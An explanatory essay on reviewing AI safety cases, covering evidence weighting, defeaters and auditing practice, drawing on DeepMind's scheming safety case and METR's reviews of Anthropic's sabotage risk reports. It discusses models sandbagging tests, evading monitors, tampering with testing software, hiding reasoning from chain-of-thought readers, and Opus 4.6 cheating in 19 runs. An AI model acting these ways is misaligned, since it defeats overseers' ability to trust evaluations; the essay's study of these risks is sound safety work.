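The ratings for stealth hide large differences between the five tests. The reviewers gave most weight to two tests, one in which the model had to carry out a cover-up from start to finish and one in which it had to phrase prohibited content so that a monitoring system wouldn't detect it. A model with the stealth of the most skilled humans should have done much better on both. They gave less weight to a longer test of strategic rule-breaking, since a model that was poor at planning or exploration would have failed it too. The two remaining tests, which involved patterns of oversight and the sabotage of a user's decisions, had even less to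 do with stealth. The reviewers' account of these two is not quite consistent, which matters to anyone combining the five results. In their appendix on weighing the evidence, they treat both as weak evidence for DeepMind's claim, but in the appendix on counter-cases they call them weak evidence against it.

The main difficulty with the situational awareness tests was that they measured the model's actions rather than its understanding. A model could fail because it doesn't understand its circumstances, but also because it is bad at using software tools, gives up early or chooses not to act. The tests also mostly ran in a single session on a Linux computer, whereas a deployed model might build up awareness over many sessions through stored memory, or find the relevant facts in its instructions. Each of these possibilities makes the model more likely to fail the tests even if DeepMind's broad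 claim is false, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

The reviewers chose not to publish numerical ratios in the main text. The probabilities would have been highly subjective, and the tests overlapped. The real disagreement was about whether the tasks measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to deployment, and more precise arithmetic wouldn't have settled either question. The two who did the weighing found that it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find the outputs directly useful. The reviewers' verbal ratings are subjective too. No numerical boundary separates "moderate" from "weak", so another team could rate the same results differently. The reasons given for each rating are therefore more informative than the rating itself.

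A developer can make this work easier by separating what it measured from what it concludes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend that the developer first make a claim about the measurement, such as "the model failed all eleven tasks", and then a claim about its significance, such as "the model lacks situational awareness". The second step is usually the doubtful one, and a reader can examine it only if the developer explains it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, found this explanation missing from a published template for AI safety cases, which puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. DeepMind's case also lacked this explanation.

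### Why overlapping tests add little

When tests are independent, a reviewer can multiply their likelihood ratios, so several weak results can together provide strong evidence. DeepMind used eleven tests of situational awareness. If each had a ratio of 2 and all were independent, their combined ratio would be 2^11, or 2,048.

However, the reviewers found that nine of the eleven tested essentially the same thing: whether the model would notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. Of the other two, one involved repairing a broken tool and the other finding information in logs. The reviewers counted about three truly distinct tests. Three independent tests, each with a ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 8. (The 2 is invented, and only the overlap comes from the review.) Repeating a similar test helps rule out a fluke, but it can't correct a fault that all the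 versions share.

Tests that look different can also share a fault. Suppose a developer runs a second set of 50 trials on another dangerous task, the model again fails every time, and the second test on its own also has a ratio of 3.8. If the 20% chance of a misleading result comes from sandbagging, a model that underperforms on one test will probably do so on the other. The probability of both results if the claim is false is then 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.077²), or about 0.205, so the combined ratio is 4.9, compared with 14.6 if the two ratios were simply multiplied. The second test multiplies the odds by only 1.3, and the limit of 5 still applies.

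Barrett and colleagues give a general formula in their 2025 paper, where E1 and E2 are two pieces of evidence:

P(C given E1 and E2) / P(C given E1) = P(E2 given C and E1) / P(E2 given E1)

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises the probability of the claim. It is largest when the second result would be unlikely given only the first, but likely if the claim is true. In one hypothetical example, a developer has to detect new kinds of cyberattack quickly, and relies on scans of criminal chat groups and reports shared by companies' security teams. The second source adds the most support if it picks up attacks that the first would miss, and little if both usually report the same attacks.

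To judge whether any two results are independent evidence for a claim, a reviewer can ask whether a single fault could explain both. The same question applies to answers to a staff survey such as Anthropic's, because colleagues hear the same stories about a model.

### What GRADE adds

Medical researchers also have to judge evidence from many imperfect studies. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that the World Health Organization has adopted for its guidelines. Raters grade the evidence for each outcome, such as death or pain, separately as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Raters then lower the grade by one or two levels for each serious problem they find in any of five categories. They can also raise it, for example when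 a treatment has a very large effect.

The review of DeepMind's case didn't use GRADE, but its findings show how a reviewer might apply the five headings to the eleven tests of situational awareness:

- Risk of bias is the chance that flaws in a study pushed the result in one direction. DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging could have lowered the model's scores but didn't rule it out, so a rater would probably lower the grade.
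- Inconsistency means that studies of the same question disagree for no clear reason. A model that passed some of the configuration tasks and failed others would raise this concern. If it failed all nine, the agreement would be only slightly reassuring, because near-copies of a test tend to agree.
- Indirectness means that the studies differ from the situation the decision is about. Single sessions on a Linux machine are a long way from deployment with memory and many tools, and a rater could reasonably lower the grade by two levels.
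- Imprecision means that the data are too few to exclude a result that would change the decision. The 50-trial test would be imprecise if a 2% success rate were dangerous. In DeepMind's case, three distinct tests are a small sample of the ways in which a model could show awareness.
- Publication bias arises when researchers are less likely to publish unwelcome results. DeepMind released its evaluations, so other people can rerun them, but they can't learn from this whether it also ran tests that it never reported.

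Publication bias can make evidence look much stronger than it is. Suppose a developer runs four independent versions of the flawed 50-trial test, each with a likelihood ratio of 3.8, and reports one in which the model failed every attempt. If the claim is false, each version has a 26% chance of giving that result, so the chance that at least one of the four gives it is 70%. The published test therefore has a ratio of about 1.4. A reviewer who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran could easily use 3.8 instead, which overstates the evidence by more than a factor of two.

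GRADE puts more emphasis on missing results and on disagreement between studies than the reviewers' three questions about DeepMind's tests do. Still, a GRADE rater who started at high and lowered the grade for bias and indirectness would end at low or very low, which fits the reviewers' judgement that the support for the broad claim was weak.

GRADE was designed for medical studies, however, and AI evaluators haven't agreed on what grade a set of model tests should start at. A reviewer also has to avoid lowering the grade twice for one fault, such as poor tools, which could count as bias or as indirectness. A very low grade means that the true answer may well differ from the one the tests suggest, not that the model is dangerous.

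### The dispute over numerical confidence

Neither a likelihood ratio for one test nor a grade for a set of tests gives the probability that the whole safety case is right. Safety engineers have proposed ways to calculate that probability since the 1990s but still disagree about whether anyone should rely on the result.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that numbers can make decisions clearer. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Numbers can also help a developer compare two arguments, find the weakest part of one, or decide how much effort to spend on a lower-risk component. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that numbers can also mislead. Before the Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk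 estimates that ignored the probability of catastrophic failure.

One of their formulas shows why confidence in the argument itself matters:

overall risk = (p × risk if the argument is right) + ((1 − p) × risk if it is wrong)

Suppose a developer's safety case puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million per year. A reviewer is 95% confident in the argument but thinks the chance would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. The overall risk is then about one in 20,000 per year, roughly 50 times the developer's figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so a reviewer should be suspicious of any very small risk estimate that comes without a statement of confidence in the reasoning.

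Finding a value for p is harder. In their 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues tried two methods that Bloomfield and Rushby then recommended. One multiplies together the confidence in each part of an argument, and the other adds up the doubts. For a seven-part fragment of a cyber misuse case, 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in every part. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be very hard to achieve, particularly for parts that involve predictions, and expected a full safety case to be harder still.

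That result may be due more to the methods than to the safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either method for general use, because the calculated confidence falls at each level of the argument, almost regardless of how the argument is structured. In their new method, the assessment depends on why the argument has several sub-claims. If two sub-claims cover different hazards, the argument needs both, but if they deal with the same hazard in different ways, the second can increase confidence.

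In the best-known criticism, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined twelve techniques. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained plausible. For nine of the techniques, they found cases where the results were implausible.

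Graydon and Holloway examined an argument that a system is safe because its engineers have dealt with each of 21 hazards. With good evidence that every hazard had been dealt with, one technique gave the conclusion a score of 0.80 out of 1. When they replaced the evidence about one hazard with results that strongly suggested the engineers had not dealt with it, the score fell only to 0.77, and the technique still rated the argument as acceptable. When they relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence about it, the score dropped to 0.08. With another technique, cutting confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 89% to 86%.

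An AI safety case could go wrong in the same way. If a developer averaged the results of 20 reassuring evaluations and one in which the model copied itself to an outside server, the average would look good, but the reviewer would need to investigate the exception.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these failures because they calculate confidence only after assessors have judged the argument logically sound and dealt with its defeaters. Strong evidence that one hazard remained would stop the process before anyone computed a score. They also multiply the score by their confidence in any condition the argument relies on. If they have 90% confidence in the rest of the argument and the hazard list has an 85% chance of being complete, overall confidence is 76.5%. They consider the example of relabelled hazards contrived, since good assessors would adjust their confidence when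 they divided a claim differently.

This is a fair answer to the counterexamples, but it relies mostly on the logical check, which people do without numbers. It also doesn't answer Graydon and Holloway's other objections. They found no trustworthy source of data on how well each type of evidence supports each type of claim, and even a sound formula gives poor results without good data. Few of the techniques came with a rule for decisions, so a reader who saw 80% confidence couldn't know whether that was enough. Empirical support for the techniques was thin, consisting mainly of an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Bloomfield and Rushby argue for their new method mathematically, and they concede that practitioners in several studies showed little enthusiasm for numerical methods.

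Graydon and Holloway suggested that researchers test whether different assessors get similar results, whether equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether low scores predict accidents. Consistent results alone wouldn't be enough, because a technique that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly consistent. In their 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues made probability estimates more reproducible by collecting them from 50 copies of a language model, each told to act as a particular kind of expert, but those estimates could agree and all be wrong.

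*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes a new technique that gives each claim separate scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This is useful in principle because it distinguishes having no evidence about a claim from having evidence against it. But in one of the paper's examples, a scenario labelled "full uncertainty" has a score of 1 for disbelief and 0 for uncertainty. An auditor who saw only the final result could not spot this confusion, so anyone who publishes a confidence figure should also publish the inputs.

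In a support audit, calculations are more useful for setting limits than for producing a single probability. Even if nobody knows the chance that a test is misleading, a reviewer can show that the test can multiply the odds that the claim is true by at most 5 if that chance is 20%, and by at most 2 if it is 50%. The reviewer can then ask the developer what evidence it has for a lower figure.

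## Missing premises and reasons for doubt

Suppose the village hall committee gets better evidence. An engineer stands barrels of water on the upstairs floor until they weigh twice as much as 120 guests, leaves them for a week and finds no damage. The committee reports the test accurately, and the test is strong evidence that the floor can carry a heavy, still load. But the committee's claim is about dancers, who put a moving load on the floor. The argument still needs the premise that a floor that holds twice the guests' weight at rest will hold the guests while they dance. A fidelity check won't reveal this missing premise, and neither will a likelihood ratio calculated for the narrower claim about still loads.

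### Writing the warrant down

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this kind of premise a "warrant" in his 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*, which divided everyday arguments into six parts. In the committee's argument, the data are the results of the barrel test, the claim is that the floor will hold the dancers, and the warrant connects the two. The committee could support the warrant with what Toulmin called backing, such as engineering tables on the force that dancers add. It could also add a qualifier, such as "probably", and a rebuttal, which names an exception, such as "unless damp has rotted the joists". A reviewer rarely needs all six parts, and writing the warrant out as a full sentence and asking what backs it usually helps most.

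Engineers who use the Assurance 2.0 framework do this more strictly. In the *Assurance 2.0* manifesto, the warrant becomes a side-claim, which the developer draws next to the step it justifies and has to support with evidence like any other claim. One example concerns a developer who claims that its testing process is sound. It offers three reasons: the program that judges the results is sound, the test procedure is sound, and the tested software is the software in actual use. All three could be true of a bad process if something else were wrong with it. The developer therefore needs a side-claim that nothing else threatens the process:

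(sound judging program and sound procedure and right software and no other threats) → sound testing process

The three reasons alone only suggest the conclusion. Adding the side-claim makes the step deductive, which means that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step in a finished case to be deductive if possible. In a draft, a developer can add an unsupported placeholder side-claim that reads "something missing here" so that nobody forgets the gap.

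This moves the uncertainty to the claim that there are "no other threats". That claim is hard to prove, but a reviewer can ask who looked for other threats and how.

Writing the premise down can also show that the claim is too imprecise. A tester may truthfully report that a system passed 1,000 tests, but even an unreliable system will eventually pass 1,000 tests if the failures in between are ignored. The manifesto's version of the claim is that the system passed that many tests in succession and had no other failures, which the test report may not support.

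Barrett's team found that side-claims were missing from DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One example is the analogy with human employees that DeepMind used to argue that a model would need top human-level stealth. The analogy needs three premises:

- ordinary oversight really has been enough to prevent severe harm by insiders;
- companies will watch AI agents at least as closely as they watch employees;
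- AI systems resemble people closely enough for the comparison to hold.

The reviewers judged that DeepMind had established none of them. DeepMind itself had listed reasons to doubt that companies would watch AI agents so closely and that the comparison was fair, but it hadn't resolved those doubts.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a specific reason for doubt. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes defeaters by the part of the argument they challenge. The examples from DeepMind's case come from the outside review.

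| Kind | Challenges | Village hall | DeepMind's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Plaster fell from the ceiling below during last month's dance class | Employees under ordinary oversight have caused very large losses |
| Undermining | The evidence | The engineer misread the scale, so the barrels weighed half as much as he wrote | DeepMind had few human results to compare with the model's, and they were noisy |
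| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Dancers jump and barrels don't | The tests mainly examined the model alone, but staff would use it with tools and memory |

A developer has to respond differently to each kind of doubt. The fallen plaster is a reason to think the floor is unsafe, so the committee should close the room. If the engineer misread the scale, the committee has lost its evidence, but the floor is no weaker than before and he can repeat the test. Repeating the test, however carefully, wouldn't show that a floor that holds stationary barrels can also hold moving dancers, so the committee needs evidence about moving loads.

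The terms aren't standard. The *Assurance 2.0* manifesto uses "undercutting" both for evidence that is merely insufficient and for a broken step in the argument. If a reviewer writes only that a claim is undercut, the developer may not know whether to run more tests or different ones.

Some faulty inferences are common enough to have names. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues published a taxonomy of fallacies for people who write or review safety arguments, based on a survey of general fallacies and another of fallacies in real safety arguments. It includes arguing from ignorance, which means treating a lack of evidence for a danger as proof that there is none, and fallacious composition, which means assuming that a system is safe because each of its parts is.

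Finding no sign of a danger is evidence that the danger is absent if the developer searched thoroughly, so calling an argument an "argument from ignorance" doesn't settle whether it is bad.

Bloomfield and Rushby try to prevent simple fallacies, such as generalising from a single case, by having developers build arguments from five standard types of step whose side-claims are already known. These steps can't prevent factual mistakes about how a system behaves or what it depends on, so someone still has to look for defeaters.

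### Removing doubts one at a time

A traditional safety case gives only the reasons in favour of its conclusion. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, point out that reviewers rely on judgement, which is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. In eliminative argumentation, the developer starts from doubts about the claim, and confidence grows as evidence removes them.

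The committee would first list reasons why the floor might not be safe for the dance. The joists may be rotten, dancers moving in step may make the floor bounce more and more, or 200 people may turn up. A carpenter then lifts some boards and finds sound wood. His finding is also open to doubt, because he may not have looked under the damp wall, so he goes back and checks there too. The committee follows each doubt in this way until it reaches evidence that nobody questions, or a step whose premise and conclusion are effectively the same.

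Confidence in a safety case should depend on how serious the doubts are as well as how many the developer has dealt with. Removing two of three doubts doesn't justify two-thirds confidence, since the remaining one may be serious enough to undermine the whole case. A developer could also inflate a simple count by listing trivial doubts and dismissing them all.

The main objection to the method is that no list of doubts is complete. The committee might answer everything on its list and still lose the floor to something nobody thought of. For example, when Barrett's team reread its first notes on DeepMind's case at the end of the project, it found several significant points that its structured analysis hadn't developed. One was that DeepMind treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, although a model might have it in part.

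Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a justified belief doesn't require certainty. In *Assurance 2.0*, they ask the developer to search comprehensively for doubts, state those that remain, examine them and make a conscious decision about each. The developer must also claim explicitly that the list is complete or, if unsure, add a branch called "other doubts".

This reply works for the doubts on the list. Readers can dispute a doubt that the developer has stated, and they know who accepted it. But nobody can consciously accept a doubt that nobody has thought of, so the claim of completeness depends on how thorough the search was. A reviewer can ask who searched, how, and whether the last people to look were still finding new problems.

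In their 2025 paper on confidence, Barrett and colleagues state that a safety case is incomplete, and does not support its top claim, until the developer has either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. They add that new threats may appear after deployment, so developers need a way to investigate new defeaters quickly, starting with the most significant.

Someone must also decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In established industries, Feakins and colleagues explain, a named risk owner makes that decision. The test in British regulation is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". The owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

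DeepMind said the defeaters it listed were important, but it expected its safety case to hold in the near future. Barrett's team took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the risks. DeepMind did not estimate those risks or explain why they were acceptable, so an outsider has no reasoning to check.

### The search for defeaters in DeepMind's case

The two reviewers who checked the logic of DeepMind's argument published a list of 20 defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument), ten of which DeepMind had already noted. Of the 20, one concerns the wording of the top claim, eight concern the tests, and eleven concern the premise about what a model would need to cause severe harm. The test results support the top claim only if that premise is true.

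Two of the defeaters are reasons to doubt that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness. A model with stealth but no situational awareness might still cause severe harm, because its instructions could contain the facts it would otherwise have to work out. A model with situational awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight, or act openly if the people around it approved.

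If the reviewers are right, a model may need only one of the two abilities, stealth or situational awareness, so DeepMind has to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks both. The reviewers recommend rewriting the argument to say this, which would make it harder to support. Suppose a reader is 90% confident that the model lacks stealth and 90% confident that it lacks situational awareness, and treats the two questions as independent. The reader can be 99% confident that the model lacks at least one ability, but only 81% confident that it lacks both.

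Even the rewritten argument might not be enough, because the deployment can supply part of each ability. Software that chains a model's actions together might combine steps that look harmless into a harmful sequence, even if the model alone lacks the stealth to plan it. DeepMind could respond by lowering the level of ability it treats as dangerous, or by restricting its claim to a deployment it describes in detail.

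### Whether CrowdStrike and Knight Capital refute the premise

Barrett's team also looked for historical counterexamples to DeepMind's claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and cited two incidents:

- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Losses in the UK alone came to an estimated $2 billion or more.
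- On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Nobody in either company needed exceptional stealth. In each, staff had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed.

DeepMind's claim uses the word "cannot", so one counterexample would refute it. Knight Capital isn't one, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The losses from the CrowdStrike outage did meet that threshold. In another paper, DeepMind described severe harm as "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and declined to set a threshold. It could therefore say that the outage was too small, but that defence would depend on a definition that isn't in the safety case.

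Under the reviewers' definition, the CrowdStrike incident refutes the claim as DeepMind's diagram states it. But the argument needs only a narrower claim, because DeepMind was concerned with a model that pursues harmful aims covertly, and both incidents were accidents. They show that a harmful change can get through without being disguised, but not that a person who wanted to do severe harm could rely on that happening. Companies may catch most such changes, and a search for famous disasters would find only the ones they missed.

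The incidents still weaken the narrower claim, because a saboteur could submit the kind of change that an honest engineer once submitted by mistake, and it would look like a mistake. How much they weaken it depends on how often ordinary controls stop such changes, and neither DeepMind nor the reviewers give a figure.

The reviewers mention a better counterexample only in passing. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion after one of its traders had concealed unauthorised bets. The loss exceeded the reviewers' threshold, and the concealment was deliberate. DeepMind could answer that its text makes an exception for the most skilled people and that the trader was one of them. That answer would require a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the outcome. If everyone who gets past oversight counts as highly skilled, no event could refute the premise.

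The reviewers' own conclusion was cautious. They wrote that the need for top human-level stealth "is not established", which the evidence supports.

### Three counter-cases

A reviewer can also organise defeaters into a counter-case. In the *Assurance 2.0* manifesto, a counter-case argues that the top claim is false. Barrett's team argued only that DeepMind had not justified its claim.

Their counter-case about the evaluations has six parts, and they consider any one sufficient if it is strong enough. Several repeat weaknesses they found in the tests, such as possible sandbagging and narrow coverage. They also object that DeepMind never argued that behavioural tests alone can support such a serious claim. Engineers in other industries combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. Tests of stealth also work only until a model becomes stealthy enough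 to defeat them.

DeepMind could fix the narrow coverage by writing more varied tests. But more tests would not help if the reviewers are right that testing a model from the outside can never give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. That objection applies to every developer that relies on such tests, and the reviewers acknowledge that the shortcomings they found reflect the state of the field.

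Another counter-case is that DeepMind relied on human oversight without specifying it or showing that it would work on AI agents.

The last counter-case is that DeepMind assessed its product but not the organisation that makes it. The reviewers identify four gaps. Test results for one version of a model may not apply to the next unless the company controls changes carefully. A model in use inside the company might tamper with the software that tests it. Commercial pressure might override safety concerns if nobody has the authority to stop a deployment. The people who run the tests may lack the necessary training, or work in a company that doesn't learn from its mistakes. Feakins and colleagues similarly argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash.

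Counter-cases are much easier to build than safety cases, because a counter-case needs only one strong defeater, while a safety case has to withstand all of them. A reviewer who presents a long counter-case should therefore say which defeater the conclusion depends on. A team that works entirely independently may also raise doubts about an argument the developer never made. To avoid this, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting from the safety case and treating each of its claims as a possible source of defeaters.

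A counter-case has its own warrants, which also need checking. Barrett's team drew detailed diagrams for two of their three counter-cases but left them out of the paper to save space, so readers can examine only the prose versions.

### Recording defeaters and leaving them open

A doubt is useful to later reviewers only if they can find out what happened to it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose recording each defeater on a standard card. They surveyed 46 papers, drew up 16 criteria for good documentation, and arranged them under six questions: what, who, when, where, why and how. A card for one of the defeaters in DeepMind's case might look like this:

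| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | A model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm; found by checking the argument's logic |
| Who | Two reviewers who took separate branches of the argument and criticised each other's findings |
| When | During the outside review published in April 2026, of DeepMind's 2025 paper |
| Where | The premise that severe harm requires both abilities |
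| Why | The model's instructions may contain the facts it would otherwise have to work out |
| How | DeepMind could show that the model lacks both abilities; not yet resolved |

A complete card would also give ratings of how severe and how likely the problem is, and the event that should prompt another review. The reviewers' published list includes neither. The card should also record any exchange between the reviewer and the developer, including rejected objections. For example, if a developer dismisses a doubt because a model has no internet access, the next reviewer needs to know this when the model gets access.

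The entry for "where" also protects the developer. In one of Gohar and colleagues' examples, a drone maker claims that its drone can fly safely in the current wind, and the defeater is that unexpected turbulence may occur at higher altitudes. If the card states the altitude, nobody can use the doubt against flights close to the ground. The proposal is new, and its designers have tried the cards on two systems but left user studies for later, so nobody yet knows whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

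*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) gives an example of an honest list of open defeaters. It adapts DeepMind's safety case to RobotCorp, a fictional company that wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write code for its robots, which work alongside people. The revised case covers three months of use, relies mainly on controls around the agent, and keeps DeepMind's argument as a secondary branch.

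The paper lists 18 defeaters and gives each a status and a severity. Only one is closed, and it concerned the warrant that oversight works as well on AI agents as on people. The team withdrew that warrant and replaced it with claims about specific controls. The other 17 defeaters remain open or unresolved. Of the 18, 11 concern the branch that the team inherited from DeepMind and plans to delete.

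Barrett and colleagues warn against treating an open defeater as evidence that the case will fail, since it shows where the developer needs more evidence or a better argument. Still, the open defeaters affect what RobotCorp can decide, so the team changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep investing in the safety case and the controls. An incomplete case can support the second decision more easily.

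RobotCorp's case includes a side-claim that the company has identified all residual risks. One open defeater for this claim is that employees may change how they work as they get used to the agent, in ways nobody can foresee. The team rates this doubt as high severity and thinks no further evidence or better argument can remove it. RobotCorp would have to accept it openly or decide not to deploy.

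Another gap concerns the top claim, which sets a safety target of 1 in 10,000. The team notes that the case contains no derivation of this number and no assessment of confidence in it. They rate the problem as moderate, but it affects how a reviewer judges everything below the top claim. If RobotCorp relied on testing alone, it would need about 30,000 failure-free trials to support this target, and about 300,000 for a target of 1 in 100,000. A reviewer can't judge whether the evidence is sufficient without knowing why the company chose one target over the other.

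The target's unit also matters. If the target meant one chance in 10,000 for each code change, and the agent made 10,000 changes, RobotCorp could meet it and still face a 63% chance of at least one harmful change. To derive the target properly, RobotCorp would decide how much harm it would tolerate over the three months and how much of that the agent may account for, then divide that share by the number of actions the agent will take.

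## Checking evidence that the company holds

The village hall committee also cites its caretaker's notebook of events in the upstairs room. The committee writes that the notebook shows 140 people have danced there on eleven occasions without damage. The careful neighbour hasn't seen the notebook. She could ask the caretaker whether the figures are right, read the notebook herself, or compare it with the hire receipts to see whether he left any evenings out.

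AI developers rely on similar evidence, such as test logs, monitoring records and the opinions of staff who work with a model, and outsiders can't look any of it up. Financial auditors have detailed rules for dealing with this problem, which they face on every job because most of what they check comes from the company they are auditing.

### What financial auditors require

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor needs evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Auditors in many other countries follow the international standard ISA 500, and the British and Irish edition, the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 500* (2013), has nearly the same definitions. (The FRC is the Financial Reporting Council, the British regulator.)

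Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a serious error is higher, and less when the evidence is better. But the PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, which is also why DeepMind's nine near-identical tests added little.

Appropriateness is the quality of evidence, which depends on its relevance and reliability. Relevance can depend on which records the auditor starts from. An auditor who suspects that a company has understated its debts won't find the missing debts by checking the recorded ones. The FRC suggests looking at unpaid invoices and later payments instead. Similarly, suppose a developer reports that its staff recorded 40 incidents and that none was serious. A reviewer who reads all 40 records may find one that the developer played down, but won't find an incident that nobody recorded.

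The PCAOB gives some general rules for judging the reliability of evidence. Evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable outsider rather than from inside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else, and when it is an original document rather than a copy. The company's own information is more reliable if the company has effective controls over it, such as limits on who can edit a log.

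When auditors use information the company produced, they have to test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls that are supposed to keep it so. They must also judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for their purpose. Accuracy and completeness need separate tests because every entry in an incident log can be correct even if some incidents were left out.

A newer rule covers outside information that the company gives the auditor in electronic form. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company handled it, and must either test whether it was changed or test the controls over it. The rule applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). When a developer forwards an outside evaluator's report, an AI reviewer also has to consider whether it was changed, and can often settle this by asking the evaluator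 for the original.

Auditors also question staff, but under both standards the answers alone are not enough to show that a control works. The FRC notes that an answer may reveal an error but can't ordinarily show that there are none. Auditors therefore also inspect documents, watch procedures, redo calculations, write to third parties and repeat some of the company's procedures themselves. However, people may work differently when an auditor is watching.

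### Sampling and materiality

Nobody can read millions of log entries, so the auditor has to choose which ones to check. The PCAOB allows auditors to test every item, to pick out specific items (the largest or most suspicious, for example), or to test a sample to learn about the whole set. Results from specific items can't be projected onto the rest. If a reviewer reads the 30 most alarming transcripts and finds that the developer handled all of them well, that finding applies only to those 30 and doesn't give a success rate for the other million. Transcripts that the developer chose would be even less informative.

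Auditors also don't pursue every error. They call a misstatement material if it could change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts, and they can start by looking at how much money it involves. Safety cases have no common unit like money, so a reviewer has to work out what would happen to the argument if a piece of evidence were wrong. Miscounting harmless sessions by a thousand may not affect a developer's conclusion at all, whereas a single overlooked transcript could overturn it. METR's severity ratings work the same way.

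### Reasonable and limited assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked the evidence. The IAASB, the international board that issued ISA 500, has a separate standard, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), that covers assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. According to ICAEW, a British professional body for accountants, this standard allows two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance requires enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, though never zero, while limited assurance requires less evidence.

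Readers can tell from the wording of the conclusion whether the assurance is reasonable or limited. FRAS Canada's *What is the difference between reasonable and limited assurance?* describes the two forms of wording under the Canadian version of the standard. With reasonable assurance, the accountant states that the information is correct in all material respects. With limited assurance, the accountant states only whether anything has come up that suggests it isn't.

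People can easily mistake the second form for the first. A reviewer could truthfully write "We found no evidence that the monitoring figures are wrong" after one phone call, even though it sounds like approval. To judge how strongly the statement supports the figures, readers need a list of what the reviewer did.

### What Anthropic showed METR

METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports. Its October 2025 review covered the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the report on Claude Opus 4.6.

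For the pilot, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could also talk to Apollo Research, another testing organisation, about what Apollo had observed in an early version of Opus 4.

METR then listed the assumptions its assessment would depend on and asked Anthropic whether it could confirm each one. One assumption was that Anthropic hadn't trained the model in a way that silently reduced a relevant ability. Another was that nobody had seen the model, or an earlier version of it, deliberately underperform in tests, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have detected this. METR published the assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers. It also asked Anthropic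 to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

To check the answers further, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published the review, METR had interviewed one person and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies with Anthropic's answers. This interview is better than none, but it can confirm only what that employee knows.

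The follow-up questions were more productive. Anthropic had first answered that it put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A model that loses reward for writing down suspicious reasoning may learn to leave it out, which would falsely reassure people who read the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR doesn't suggest that the first answer was dishonest, but a reviewer who had stopped there would have accepted a doubtful statement about the company's training process. The correction also depended on Anthropic being willing to investigate its own training.

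METR began reviewing the Opus 4.6 report on February 11, 2026. It again received the unredacted report and a draft of the internal critique, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's account of the process mentions no staff interviews. METR also had its own evidence from measuring how long a task each model could complete. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, though the comparison is rough because METR had used different infrastructure and different ways of detecting cheating. METR used this evidence to question how far Anthropic's efforts to make the model honest had succeeded.

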